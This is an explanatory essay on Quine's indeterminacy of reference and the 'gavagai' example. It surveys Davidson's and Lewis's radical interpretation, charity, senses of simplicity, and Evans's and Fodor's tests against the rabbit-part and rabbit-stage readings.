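# Simplicity and ontological commitment as grounds for choosing between rival interpretations of a speaker's language

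## Interpreting a speaker from scratch

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a speaker's words mean, and what the speaker believes and wants, with no prior knowledge of the language. It is mostly a thought experiment, since working linguists nearly always find somebody who speaks a little of both languages. Philosophers use it to ask how far a speaker's words and actions settle what the words mean. They worry that several incompatible accounts of a language might fit everything its speakers say and do. One way to choose among them is to prefer the simplest, for instance by presuming that the speaker talks about few kinds of things, or that a word which behaves uniformly in accepted inferences has one meaning.

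The standard example comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined in *Word and Object* (1960) a field linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess. To test the guess, she has to ask as well as listen. If the speaker has volunteered the words for "animal", "white" and "rabbit" each on a different occasion, nothing so far suggests that the word for "animal" applies wherever the word for "rabbit" does. So the linguist says "Gavagai?" in one situation after another and notes whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither. She also has to guess which of his replies, "Evet" or "Yok", means "yes" and which means "no". She does this partly by repeating the speaker's own remarks back to him, since the word he usually answers with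 is probably "yes".

These trials establish what Quine calls the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai", which is the set of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to agree, paired with the set that would prompt him to disagree. He counts stimulations (patterns of light reaching the eye, and their counterparts for the other senses) rather than rabbits, because a good enough fake rabbit would get the same answer as a real one. If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, the linguist can translate one by the other. She might be wrong about the match, but only in the way any generalization from samples might be wrong.

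The trouble starts when the linguist moves from the whole utterance to the word. "Gavagai" might be true of rabbits, of rabbit stages (momentary temporal slices of a rabbit's life), or of undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear on a living rabbit. A rabbit is in view exactly when a rabbit stage and some undetached rabbit parts are, so no scene will ever prompt a "yes" on one reading and a "no" on another. Quine adds two odder candidates that the same tests cannot rule out, the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits and the abstract property of rabbithood.

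These readings give "gavagai" different extensions. The extension of a general term is the collection of things it is true of. For example, the extension of "planet" includes Mars but not the Moon. The readings in terms of rabbits, stages and parts also differ in the term's division of reference, which is what counts as one instance. "Sheep" divides its reference over whole animals, so a field with three of them contains three sheep, and their legs don't count as separate instances.

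### Why pointing does not help

Pointing separates these readings only if a question about sameness or number goes with it. A finger aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at a stage of the rabbit and at some part of it, and a finger aimed at the ear is also aimed at the rabbit. The linguist might therefore touch the ear, then the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to rule out the reading "rabbit part", since an ear is not a foot.

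It does so only if she has translated "is the same as" correctly, and her evidence for that translation is of the same kind as her evidence for "gavagai". Quine points out that the phrase she takes for "are the same" might mean "are stages of the same animal". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* makes the same point with parts instead of stages. Each odd reading of the noun comes with an odd reading of the phrase that compensates for it.

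| "Gavagai" read as | The phrase for "same" read as | Answer after two pointings at one rabbit | Answer after pointings at two rabbits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rabbit | "is the same as" | yes | no |
| rabbit stage | "is a stage of the same animal as" | yes | no |
| undetached rabbit part | "is part of the same rabbit as" | yes | no |

Asking "One gavagai or two?" runs into the same difficulty, because the linguist has to translate the plural before she can use it. Some of the grammar is easier to test. A particle expresses negation if adding it to any short sentence turns agreement into disagreement and vice versa, and Quine gives similar tests for "and" and "or". He finds no such test for "all", plural endings or "same". Whether "All rabbits are timid" is true depends on which objects "rabbit" is true of, and the rival interpretations disagree about that.

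Quine thought the canceling out could extend through a whole language, but he did not construct an example. He conceded that doing so would take a second complete translation of some language, made independently of the first, and said that both sets of hypotheses "may be presumed possible". His argument depends heavily on that presumption, which Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor challenged in their replies. J. Robert G. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, cites these replies as the leading counterexamples.

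### From translation to interpretation

Quine called the linguist's project radical translation. The linguist produces a manual that pairs sentences of one language with sentences of another. To do this, she cuts utterances into recurring pieces, guesses an English equivalent for each piece, and keeps the guesses that agree with the trials. Someone could own such a manual without knowing what any of it means, just as a person who knows neither Hungarian nor Finnish could own a Hungarian–Finnish dictionary.

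Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, proposed that a radical interpreter instead build a theory that states, in the interpreter's own language, the truth condition of every sentence the speaker might utter. A truth condition is how things must be for a sentence to be true. For example, "Es regnet", said by a German speaker, is true if and only if it is raining where she is. Since a language has infinitely many sentences, the theory cannot list these conditions one by one. It assigns references to names and conditions of application to predicates, and derives the truth conditions from those. From here on, "interpretation" means a systematic assignment of this sort.

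Davidson also changed the evidence. Quine allowed only agreement and disagreement prompted by stimulation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson let the interpreter start from the fact that the speaker holds a given sentence true on a given occasion, for example that she holds "Es regnet" true while it is raining near her. He also looked for the cause of the utterance in the world, in the rain or the rabbit, rather than at the speaker's sensory surfaces. The two never settled this disagreement. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) still located stimulation at the nerve endings, though he had given up the idea that linguist and speaker must share stimulations. He now thought that the linguist imagines how the scene looks from where the speaker is standing.

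Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes. This creates the central difficulty in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (Davidson 1974), because the interpreter cannot begin with detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs and so has to work out beliefs and meanings together. Suppose a speaker calls emeralds "blue". The interpreter can say that the speaker means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson holds that nothing in the world settles which reading is correct, provided that the interpreter keeps to her choice and adjusts everything else to fit.

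David Lewis (1974) widened the problem again in *Radical Interpretation*. He gives the interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his movements, his history, the particles that compose him, and what causes what inside him. From these facts the interpreter has to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis lists six constraints on a solution. It should give Karl beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for what he does, and that are roughly the ones he ought to have. It should represent him as taking part in a general practice of saying what is true. The theory of his language should be finitely specifiable and preferably "reasonably uniform and simple". Finally, his beliefs should normally show in his speech, and they should be the same whether the interpreter states them in Karl's language or in her own.

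Davidson's problem is then one part of Lewis's. Lewis doubted that this part was worth treating separately, because doing so means inferring Karl's beliefs mainly from his speech and neglecting his nonverbal behavior. Lewis preferred to determine Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all of his behavior and the evidence he has had over his life, and only then to assign meanings to his words.

### What charity contributes

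All three rely on charity, the principle of preferring interpretations on which the speaker is mostly right or mostly reasonable, though they understand it slightly differently. For Quine it is a maxim of good translation. If a speaker seems to be saying something startlingly false, a mistake by the translator is more likely than foolishness in the speaker. He notes that we also apply the maxim within our own language. When somebody answers a question with "Yes and no", we assume that the question is ambiguous and that the person is affirming one meaning and denying the other. Someone might answer "Is the curry hot?" this way when the curry is spicy but has just come out of the fridge.

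In this account, simplicity can outweigh charity. Quine's linguist may translate a firmly held local belief as "All rabbits are men reincarnate", but only if avoiding that result would make her other hypotheses much more complicated. In the later book, Quine describes the translator as weighing odd beliefs against odd grammar, and says there is no common scale for comparing them.

Davidson's interpreter aims to make the speaker intelligible, which sometimes means ascribing a false belief to her because it is the understandable one to have. Lewis gives a more exact condition. Roughly, there should be one way of learning from evidence that would have led us to our beliefs given our histories, and Karl to his given his, with a similar condition on basic values. So an interpreter should credit Karl with the mistakes that she would have made in his place. Colin McGinn denies that interpretation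 needs such charity. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, he argues that if interpretation were charitable by nature, traditional skeptical worries about the external world could not arise, which he finds absurd. He would have the interpreter begin with what the speaker perceives, then move on to beliefs and meanings.

The principle of charity does little to settle the meaning of "gavagai". Whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached rabbit part, so a speaker who says that one is present speaks the truth on either reading. If the compensating translations work, his other sentences keep their truth values too, and all the readings give him equally many true beliefs. Requiring his beliefs to be reasonable helps a little more, since talk of rabbit stages seems a strange habit for anyone to acquire, but the choice then depends on that strangeness, which still has to be explained.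 Lewis did not think that the example had an objective answer. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says of the tribe, "You can give their language a good grammar of either kind".

### Believing an interpretation and its being correct

Which interpretation an interpreter should believe, given what she has observed, is a separate question from what makes an interpretation correct. A muddy footprint is a reason to believe that a burglar has large feet, but it does not make his feet large. Scoring more goals than the other team, by contrast, is what makes a team the winner.

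Lewis asks what makes an interpretation of Karl correct, or "how do the facts determine these facts?", rather than how anyone could find out what Karl means. He uses the interpreter who knows all of physics to dramatize this question. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) adds that the scheme of interpretation that best satisfies the constraints, for Karl and others of his kind taken together, is "ipso facto correct". He draws a comparison with a mass-produced pocket calculator. A hardware state counts as storing a certain number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model generally, and it counts as storing that number even in a defective machine where it does something else.

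If simplicity is among the constraints, then on this view it would be part of what makes an interpretation correct, rather than evidence that it is correct. Quine's linguist treats simplicity differently. If she had to match two native words, one short and one long, with rabbits and rabbit parts, she would give the short word to rabbits because conspicuous whole objects are more likely to have short names. Quine has no objection to this working rule, as long as nobody mistakes it for a law of how people speak.

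Evidence can run out in two ways. Nobody can now discover how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head on the morning he died, but there was some number, so the evidence underdetermines the answer. There is no fact about how many hairs Hamlet had, because the play does not give a number and there is nothing else to consult. The inscrutability of reference is the thesis that the choice among rabbits, rabbit stages and rabbit parts as what a word refers to is like the case of Hamlet. Quine writes that when the linguist makes this choice, there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

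Noam Chomsky objected that every theory goes beyond its evidence, and that nobody concludes from this that physics has no subject matter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine replied that translation is worse off than physics, because rival translations remain open even after we settle on a complete physical theory that includes every truth about nature. Whether he is right depends on which physical facts bear on meaning. Quine counts only dispositions to speak. He grants that a bilingual person's way of matching sentences may be "somehow in his nerves", but answers that another bilingual could be wired differently and still speak exactly the same way within each language. A critic who thinks that the wiring, or a word's causal history, helps determine what the word refers to will accept that behavior underdetermines reference but maintain that there is a fact about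 what the word refers to.

In *Dissonant Notes on the Theory of Reference*, Stephen Stich applies Quine's own standard to the notion of extension. By that standard, a theory draws "a distinction without a difference" if it separates two hypotheses about a word that all verbal behavior supports equally. Quine distrusted the notion of sameness of meaning because it lacked behavioral tests, but he claimed that notions such as extension and truth were in far better order. Stich argues that extension is no better off than sameness of meaning by Quine's standard.

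There are milder positions. Quine later separated the indeterminacy of reference, in which odd readings of words cancel out inside a sentence, from a stronger and more controversial thesis about the translation of whole sentences. "Gavagai" was an example only of the indeterminacy of reference, since as a sentence it translates firmly as "Lo, a rabbit", however one interprets the noun. Davidson accepted that several schemes of reference would serve equally well and compared them to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales. Nobody takes the existence of both scales as a reason to doubt that things have temperatures. Lewis thought it hopeless to deny that, without some further constraint on the parts, the truth conditions of whole sentences leave the meanings of their parts open. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about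 Karl's beliefs, his desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If shown such a pair, he would conclude that the list of constraints was incomplete.

So a preference for the simpler interpretation could help the linguist discover an independent fact about what the speaker's words refer to, help determine what they refer to, or be a convenience for the linguist where there is no fact about what they refer to.

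### Four things "simpler" can mean

According to Quine, the linguist assumes by default that the speaker shares the linguist's view of what exists, and departs from that assumption only where another course "offers striking simplifications". He does not say what becomes simpler, and there are at least four candidates.

One interpretation can be simpler than another because it commits the speaker to fewer kinds of things. A speaker's ontological commitments are the things that must exist for what he says to be true. Anyone who says "Two of my debts are overdue", for example, is committed to the existence of debts. Suppose an interpreter reads "gavagai" as true of undetached rabbit parts and the speaker's word for trees as true of whole trees. This reading commits the speaker to both whole bodies and attached parts of bodies. Reading "gavagai" as true of whole rabbits instead would commit him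 only to whole bodies.

An interpretation can also be simpler because it gives each word fewer senses. If the speakers apply the phrase for "same" to stones and rivers as freely as to rabbits, an interpreter might read it as "is part of the same rabbit as" when they apply it to rabbits and as plain identity everywhere else. This gives the phrase two meanings, while a rival interpretation gives it one.

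The semantic theory, the set of rules from which the truth conditions follow, can be shorter. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, offers a toy language with ten names, ten one-place predicates, "not" and "and". The names and predicates combine into a hundred basic sentences. A theory that states a truth condition for each of these separately needs 102 rules, counting one each for "not" and "and". A theory with a rule for each name and each predicate needs 22. The shorter theory has to use the notion of reference, though, and the longer one gets by with truth alone, so Williams distinguishes economy in the number of rules from economy in the kinds of notion they employ. (He also shows that a theory with systematically scrambled references can deliver equivalent truth conditions.)

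Finally, an interpretation can be simpler because the interpreter has to believe in fewer things to state it. She must believe in propositions if she describes Karl's beliefs as relations to them, and in sets if she treats extensions as sets. She has these commitments even if Karl talks only about goats, and she can report that he believes in spirits without believing in them herself. Lewis called this kind of economy "an unnecessary distraction" for someone interested in mind and language, and wrote of propositions that, dispensable or not, "at least they seem harmless".

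## Testing which descriptions a speaker allows to go together

Asking whether a gavagai is present cannot separate Quine's readings, because the speaker's answer is the same on all of them. Asking about combinations of words looks more promising. A speaker might say yes to "white" and yes to "rabbit" in a scene where he would say no to "white rabbit". In *Identity and Predication* (1975), Gareth Evans used such phrases to argue against the rival readings, and Jerry Fodor later adapted the argument to pairs of nouns like "rabbit" and "ear".

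### White rabbits and white feet

Quine thought compound phrases would not help the linguist choose between rival interpretations. People learn "white rabbit" much as they learn "rabbit", by hearing it in the right scenes, so if "rabbit" might be true of rabbit parts, "white rabbit" might be too. In his view, only the vocabulary of counting and sameness could settle how a word divides its reference, but the linguist can reinterpret that vocabulary too.

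Evans thought the evidence became relevant earlier than this. As Calvo Garzon (1999) explains in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, Evans wanted an interpretation to explain why speakers accept a compound phrase in some scenes and not in others, given what each word contributes. A brown rabbit next to a white bucket is enough for "white here and rabbit here", but "white rabbit" requires the white to be on the rabbit. To show that even this is not enough, Evans imagines several brown rabbits huddled together so that their white tails form one continuous white patch. Speakers would still reject "white rabbit", even though there is a large area of white on the rabbits. They accept it only when the white is spread in the right way within the boundaries of a single rabbit.

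The natural explanation is that "rabbit" is true of whole rabbits and that "white" states a condition a rabbit has to meet. Evans concludes that understanding such phrases systematically "requires mastery of the identity conditions of rabbits", or a grasp of where one rabbit ends and the next begins. He then tries to construct a different explanation of the same answers that a defender of Quine could offer. If "rabbit" is true of undetached rabbit parts, the defender has to say what "white" is true of.

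An interpretation could take the word we would translate as "rabbit" to be true of rabbit parts, and the word we would translate as "white" to be true of white things. A brown rabbit's white foot is both white and a rabbit part, so this interpretation predicts that the speaker will agree to "white rabbit" when he sees that rabbit, but he won't.

To avoid this, we could interpret "white" as true only of the parts of white rabbits. This excludes the foot, since it belongs to a brown rabbit. But it also excludes everything else that isn't part of a white rabbit, including every part of a house, so on this interpretation the speaker would never agree to "white house".

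The remaining proposal is that "white" is true of the parts of white things in general. This covers white rabbits and white houses, but the brown rabbit with a white foot is again a counterexample. A toe on that foot is both a rabbit part and part of a white thing, the foot.

| "White" is true of | "White rabbit?" asked of a white rabbit | "White house?" asked of a white house | "White rabbit?" asked of a brown rabbit with a white foot |
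| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| white things | yes | yes | yes (wrong) |
| parts of white rabbits | yes | no (wrong) | no |
| parts of white things | yes | yes | yes (wrong) |
| The speaker's actual answer | yes | yes | no |

The philosopher Christopher Hookway replied to Evans's argument by proposing that "white" is true of the parts of white animals when it occurs together with "rabbit", and of white things when it occurs anywhere else. Calvo Garzon narrows "animal" to "rabbit" and argues, correctly, that the amended rule matches every answer the speaker gives. But the rule still needs two conditions for "white", and Calvo Garzon points out that an interpreter who wanted to read every noun in terms of parts would need further clauses for cats, cows, sheets of paper and so on, perhaps without end. Evans's argument therefore shows that the rabbit-part reading is more complicated, but not that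 it is impossible.

### Parts that no word can tell apart

Evans found a second difficulty more interesting. He considers a very simple language, in which nouns like "rabbit" combine only with adjectives like "white" and "furry" and with a word for "not". Any condition for "white" that deals correctly with the white-footed rabbit must hold of all of a rabbit's parts or none of them. If every adjective works like this, the speakers cannot say that one part of a rabbit differs from another.

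This is especially awkward for Quine, because he had a test for which phrase in a language means "is the same as". Wilcock (2001), in *The Naturalization of Intentionality*, describes its two conditions. Everything must bear the relation to itself, and whatever is true of a thing must be true of anything it bears the relation to. In Evans's simple language, "is part of the same rabbit as" meets both. So by Quine's own test, the phrase that the rival interpreter reads as "is part of the same rabbit as" means "is the same as", and there is no longer any reason to say that the speakers are talking about parts.

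A defender of the rabbit-part reading might look for words that distinguish one part of a rabbit from another. Evans considers single words that we would translate as "partly red" and "partly green". The defender could translate "There is a rabbit here and it is partly red" as "There is a rabbit part here and it is red". Speakers would agree to both in the same scenes. But they also sometimes agree to "There is a rabbit here and it is partly red and partly green", and the same method translates this as a report of a rabbit part that is both red and green. A rabbit with a red ear and a green tail has no such part, if we ignore larger parts that are red in one place and green in another.

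Calvo Garzon replies that Hookway's trick works here too. When "partly red" occurs with "rabbit", an interpreter can take it to be true of every part of a partly red rabbit. "Partly green" is then true of the two-colored rabbit's red ear, because the ear is part of a partly green rabbit, so the prediction is correct. The general rules for "partly" need separate clauses for different combinations of words, and are long enough that Calvo Garzon calls them somewhat baroque. Evans had allowed for this kind of reply, ending his paper by saying that he had not proved Quine's readings unworkable and that an ingenious person might show that "the difficulties are less severe than they look".

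### Fodor's version

Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, had a different reason for caring about rabbit parts. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he defended the view that thoughts get their content by carrying information about the world. Brook and Stainton (1997) explain in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* that information here means covariation. A fuel gauge carries information about the fuel in a tank because its needle rises and falls with the level. Similarly, a symbol in somebody's head might mean rabbit because rabbits cause it to occur as a matter of law.

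A theory that relies only on laws connecting things with symbols cannot distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part". In Quine's example, every possible scene that contains a rabbit also contains an undetached rabbit part, and vice versa, so if a law connects rabbits with a symbol, another law connects undetached rabbit parts with the same symbol. Yet the two expressions differ in meaning, because a rabbit's foot that is still attached is an undetached rabbit part but not a rabbit.

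Fodor therefore also considered which inferences a speaker is willing to draw. He noticed that rabbits and their undetached parts always appear together but are compatible with different further descriptions. For example, "ear" can describe an undetached rabbit part but not a rabbit.

Wilcock's own example is a drawing in which a point, A, lies within both a square and a triangle. One linguist takes the speaker's word "square" to be true of squares, and the other takes it to be true of the undetached parts of squares. They agree about every scene in which the speaker will say "square". But they should disagree about whether the speaker will ever describe one thing as "a square and a triangle", because nothing is both a square and a triangle, while many things are part of both a square and a triangle.

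Williams gives the version with rabbits, which goes as follows.

1. The rival interpreter reads "rabbit" as true of undetached rabbit parts and "ear", in the same spirit, as true of undetached parts of ears, counting the ear itself as one of them.
2. Take a rabbit's ear and call it A. It is part of a rabbit, so "A is a rabbit" is true on this interpretation. It is also part of an ear, so "A is an ear" is true as well.
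3. If both sentences are true of the same thing, so is "A is a rabbit and an ear".
4. The speaker never accepts this sentence.

Fodor assumes for the sake of argument that the speaker is always right about whether his own sentences are true, so the rival interpreter cannot explain the refusal as a mistake. Changing what "ear" is true of does not help either. Williams observes that any plausible choice will include some rabbit parts, and even one is enough to make something both "a rabbit" and "an ear". This is an advantage over Evans's example, in which the defender could hope to find a better condition for "white". Fodor guessed that the method would generalize. For any odd reading of a word, some further description should fit the things the odd reading picks out but not the things we ordinarily take the word to be about.

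### Keeping "A" fixed

Most of the difficulty is in the third step, though it looks trivial. Suppose the linguist points at a rabbit's ear and asks "Is that a rabbit?" and then "Is that an ear?" The speaker may well answer yes both times. The rival interpreter will say that the speaker has described one thing, the ear, in two ways. An ordinary interpreter will say that the speaker took "that" to mean the whole animal the first time and the ear the second time. The linguist cannot decide between these explanations from two separate yeses, because a speaker can call one thing a rabbit and another an ear without contradiction.

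The test requires a sentence that applies both descriptions to a single subject, as "A is F and G" does in English. Conjunction reduction is the step from "A is F and A is G" to "A is F and G", and people take it only if they think "A" refers to the same thing both times. For example, somebody might accept "The bank is muddy and the bank is closed on Sundays", thinking first of a river and then of a business, but would shorten this to "The bank is muddy and closed on Sundays" only as a joke.

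The linguist still has to find the construction that works like "F and G" in the speaker's language. Fodor gives a criterion, which Wilcock quotes. Write the unknown construction as "A is F * G". It joins predicates in the way "and" does if it meets two conditions:

- The speaker always takes "A is F * G" to imply "A is F and A is G".
- Whenever the speaker is prepared to accept "A is F * G", he is prepared to infer it from "A is F and A is G".

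These conditions cover what the speaker infers as well as what he accepts. His inferences matter because, as Wilcock notes, a list of the sentences he holds true would not be enough to identify the construction.

Fodor can then predict different behavior from speakers who mean different things. In Brook and Stainton's example, a speaker who means rabbit by "rabbit" will apparently never accept "A is a rabbit and a front half of a rabbit". A speaker who means rabbit part by "rabbit", and part of a front half by "front half of a rabbit", will sometimes accept it, for instance when A is an eye or a nose.

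### What the test takes for granted

The test depends on four assumptions, each of which gives the rival interpreter somewhere to push.

- The linguist has correctly identified "and". Fodor helps himself to the "and" that joins whole sentences, for which Quine had a behavioral test, and uses it to find the "and" that joins predicates.
- "A" refers to the same thing throughout. If it refers to an ear in one place and a foot in another, nothing follows about whether a single thing is both F and G.
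- Each predicate has one meaning. If "rabbit" were true of rabbit parts on its own and of whole rabbits in the phrase "a rabbit and an ear", the rival interpreter would also expect the speaker to reject the phrase.
- The predicates concern the same kind of thing. An interpreter might take "rabbit" to be true of parts that last for years and "ear" to be true of momentary stages of ears. Nothing is both, so this interpreter would expect a refusal too.

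The linguist can avoid relying on the name "A" by asking about "There is something that is both a rabbit and an ear", which contains no name. Williams thinks this sentence is harder for Quine's side than the ones Fodor used. But it relies on the linguist's translation of "there is", and Wilcock offers a rival reading of that phrase. On his reading, "There is a rabbit" means roughly that there is a rabbit part and something made up of exactly the things that belong with that part. "There is something that is both a rabbit and an ear" would then require one thing to be made up of all the parts of a rabbit and also of all the parts of an ear, and nothing is. So this interpretation predicts the speaker's refusal.

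The reply works, but Wilcock acknowledges that it has a drawback. The thing made up of all those parts is a rabbit. On this reading the word "rabbit" is true of parts, but the speaker's sentences still commit him to the existence of whole rabbits, so the rival interpretation no longer differs from the ordinary one on what the speaker thinks exists.

Wilcock also draws on Fodor's argument about the compensating reading of "same". A speaker will count a rabbit's hind leg and front leg as the same gavagai, but not as the same leg. No single relation between parts fits both judgments, so the rival interpreter needs one relation for rabbits, another for legs, and another for whatever else has parts that the speaker has words for.

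### Why stages are harder to catch

The compatibility test provides much weaker evidence against the reading of "rabbit" as true of rabbit stages. A rabbit has many parts at any moment, so some of them can be ears, but it has only one complete stage at that moment. That stage is as big as the rabbit and an ear stage is smaller, so nothing is both a rabbit stage and an ear stage. Someone who reads both nouns in terms of stages therefore expects the speaker to reject "A is a rabbit and an ear", just as an ordinary interpreter does. Evans's white-footed rabbit does not count against this reading either, because a stage of a brown rabbit with a white foot is a brown stage with a white foot.

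Fodor did argue against rabbit stages, in a note. He says that a rabbit and its ears normally exist at the same times, so a time slice that includes one will generally include the other, whereas nothing can be both a rabbit and a rabbit's ear. This seems to be a mistake. A slice of a rabbit includes a slice of its ear as a part, just as a car includes a carburetor, and it does not follow that anything is both a car and a carburetor. The argument would be better if a rabbit stage were a slice of the rabbit and everything around it, but Quine's rabbit stages include only the rabbit.

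Combinations that involve time look more promising. For example, speakers will say that a rabbit is three years old, but no momentary stage is. However, the rival interpreter can read "is three years old" as "is a stage of something three years old", the same sort of adjustment Quine made for "same".

Evans's objection to stages concerns tense. He asks how "A rabbit was running" could be true if "rabbit" is true only of momentary things. Suppose that a stage counts as running if any stage of the same rabbit runs. Then a rabbit that runs once is running at every moment of its life. Suppose instead that "was running" is true of a stage if an earlier stage of the same rabbit was running. Then the sentence should be false if the rabbit dropped dead in mid-stride, because there is no later stage for "was running" to be true of. Williams is convinced by Crispin Wright's and Mark Richard's rebuttals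 of this argument. The second problem goes away if "was" governs the whole sentence, so that "A rabbit was running" is true if, at some earlier time, there was a rabbit stage that was running then. An interpreter who favors stages still needs a full treatment of tense, but Evans did not show that such a treatment is impossible.

### Gates, Ray and the language of thought

In a comment on Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf recalls that Fodor's chapter on the test was a response to criticism in a dissertation by Gary Gates, who had taught Weiskopf. The post is about attempts to explain in purely natural terms, such as causes and laws, how a mental state comes to mean something. Frances Egan, another philosopher in the discussion, says that these theories still face the original problem, because the natural relations they rely on connect a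 mental state to cow stages and undetached cow parts as well as to cows.

In *The price of information*, Gates (1996) argues that no currently popular type of theory can solve the "gavagai" problem. He thinks failing to solve it leads to absurd conclusions about the world outside the mind, rather than about one's own mental life. He also considers several repairs, but objects that each takes the theorist further from explaining meaning in natural terms. Weiskopf thinks Gates makes a good case against Fodor's solution and its most plausible variants.

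Fodor's test might run into this objection because it needs facts about what a speaker accepts and what he infers from what. If we can identify those facts only by knowing what his symbols mean, the theory has assumed some of what it was supposed to explain. Brook and Stainton have a related worry. They would like an argument that Fodor can separate, as his test requires, cases in which a speaker combines two predicates because of the form of the sentences from cases in which the speaker does so because of evidence about the world.

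Greg Ray (1997) objected more directly, with three counterexamples to the proposal. He concluded that a speaker's willingness to draw inferences cannot distinguish contents as finely as Fodor needs.

Jerome Wakefield later defended the test against both Gates and Ray. He argued that it survives their objections if we take it to be aimed mainly at the language of thought, the system of symbols in which, on Fodor's view, the brain reasons. A linguist studying a spoken language has to work out what the speaker is pointing at and which of his noises means "and". The language of thought needs no such interpreter, since its symbols are physical structures and its inferences are operations that turn some of these structures into others, whether or not anybody observes them. The question is then what makes a symbol mean rabbit, rather than how an outsider could find out that it does.

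Moving the test inside the head does not explain what connects an operation on symbols with the fact that nothing is both a rabbit and the front half of one, as Brook and Stainton point out. Fodor could define two predicates as incompatible if the speaker's mind will not combine them, but they call this "a desperate expedient". Otherwise he needs a mechanism to ensure that the predicates the mind will not combine are the ones that really are incompatible, and he does not supply one.

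Their alternative is to drop the test and use a richer notion of information. Rabbits and rabbit parts have different causal powers, so they affect a speaker differently in detail even if the two always occur together. On this view, if the powers of rabbits are what keep uses of the word "rabbit" correlated with the presence of rabbits, the word means rabbit. This seems too quick, because when somebody sees a rabbit, the light reaching the eye comes from the side facing them, which is an undetached rabbit part. To treat the whole rabbit as the cause that matters, we need a reason for preferring one causal explanation to another.

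Dan Ryder, another commenter on Gualtiero's post, acknowledges that he needs such a reason. He argues that our visual system evolved to track objects rather than undetached parts of objects, because the most natural causal explanation of how it evolved mentions objects. He admits that this assumes some ways of dividing up the world are more natural than others, and that a critic could accuse him of begging the question.

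Wakefield defends Fodor's test against Gates and Ray but rejects it on other grounds. He thinks Fodor had no right to assume that all of a speaker's predicates concern the same kind of thing, or to rely on predicate conjunction to rule out ambiguity.

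## Preferring interpretations with fewer kinds of things

The homogeneity presumption is the assumption that a speaker's predicates all apply to things of the same general kind. An interpreter who makes this presumption and takes "rabbit" to be true of things that last for years will take "ear" to be true of such things too, unless the speaker gives her a reason not to. Fodor's compatibility test depends on this presumption. In the test, the speaker's refusal to call anything "a rabbit and an ear" counts as evidence that "rabbit" is not true of rabbit parts. Without the presumption, a rival interpreter can mix kinds and predict the same refusal.

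### Mixing parts with stages

Suppose that "rabbit" is true of undetached rabbit parts, which last for months or years, and that "ear" is true of momentary stages of ears, such as an ear as it is at noon. Then "rabbit" is true of a rabbit's left ear, but "ear" is not, because the left ear lasts too long. Nothing lasts both for months and for only a moment, so on this reading "rabbit" and "ear" are never true of the same thing.

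| "Rabbit" is true of | "Ear" is true of | Is anything both? | Predicted answer to "a rabbit and an ear" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| whole rabbits | ears | no | no |
| lasting parts of rabbits | lasting parts of ears | yes, the ear itself | yes (wrong) |
| rabbit stages | ear stages | no | no |
| lasting parts of rabbits | ear stages | no | no |

The speaker's refusal is evidence against only the second row. To conclude that "rabbit" is not true of rabbit parts at all, Fodor has to exclude the last row on other grounds, which the homogeneity presumption would provide.

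The rest of the language limits how an interpreter can mix kinds, but not by much. Speakers accept "A is a rabbit and an animal", so "animal" has to be true of some lasting rabbit parts. They accept "A is an ear and an organ", so "organ" has to be true of some ear stages. To make "Rabbits have ears" true, the interpreter has to read "have" so that a rabbit's foot can have an ear stage. She can do this by saying that the foot has the ear stage if both belong to the same rabbit. In general, she must find something that fits both descriptions when a speaker accepts them together, but she can assign them to different kinds when he rejects the pair.

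Wakefield (2003), in *Fodor on Inscrutability*, concludes that attempts to explain meaning in natural terms still have no answer to Quine, partly because Fodor gives no warrant for the homogeneity presumption. The objection is particularly awkward for Fodor because he wanted to say what makes a symbol in somebody's head mean rabbit. A field linguist can adopt homogeneity as a working rule and drop it if it leads her astray, but a working rule for interpreters does not make a symbol mean anything. Fodor also cannot get homogeneity from his notion of information, which separates ears from ear stages no better than it separates rabbits from rabbit parts. He could say that a symbol's meaning depends partly on whether the whole system of symbols applies to one kind of thing, but he would then have to explain why, since people think about things of many kinds.

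### Uniform readings

Even if the presumption is justified, it excludes only mixed readings. Reading every noun as true of parts assigns them all to one kind, and so does reading every noun as true of stages. Fodor's test then counts against the parts reading, but the stages reading passes both tests.

Even the ordinary reading may not be uniform. On that reading, "rabbit" is true of whole animals and "ear" is true of attached parts of animals. If wholes and attached parts are different kinds of things, the ordinary interpreter mixes kinds, while her rival puts everything under "part". She will probably reply that rabbits and ears are both lasting physical objects. That is true, but it counts the division between lasting and momentary things and ignores the one between wholes and parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* notes that judgments of parsimony depend on how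 one divides the world into kinds, and asks whether broad divisions, such as the one between mental and physical things, should count for more than narrow ones. Perhaps the division between lasting and momentary things is broad enough to matter more. Still, the interpreter brings this classification with her, and someone who classified things differently would get a different count.

A similar problem comes from a theory about how things last. Some philosophers think that a rabbit is spread out over time and consists of its stages, much as a road consists of stretches of road. Williams gives an interpretation of English that suits this theory. In it, "rabbit" is true of the whole rabbit from birth to death, but "white" is true of stages, because an animal can be white in winter and brown in summer. "That rabbit is white" is true now if the rabbit's present stage is white. Williams remarks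 in a footnote that, strictly speaking, nothing is then both white and a rabbit, although the interpretation's rules still make the sentence "There are white rabbits" true.

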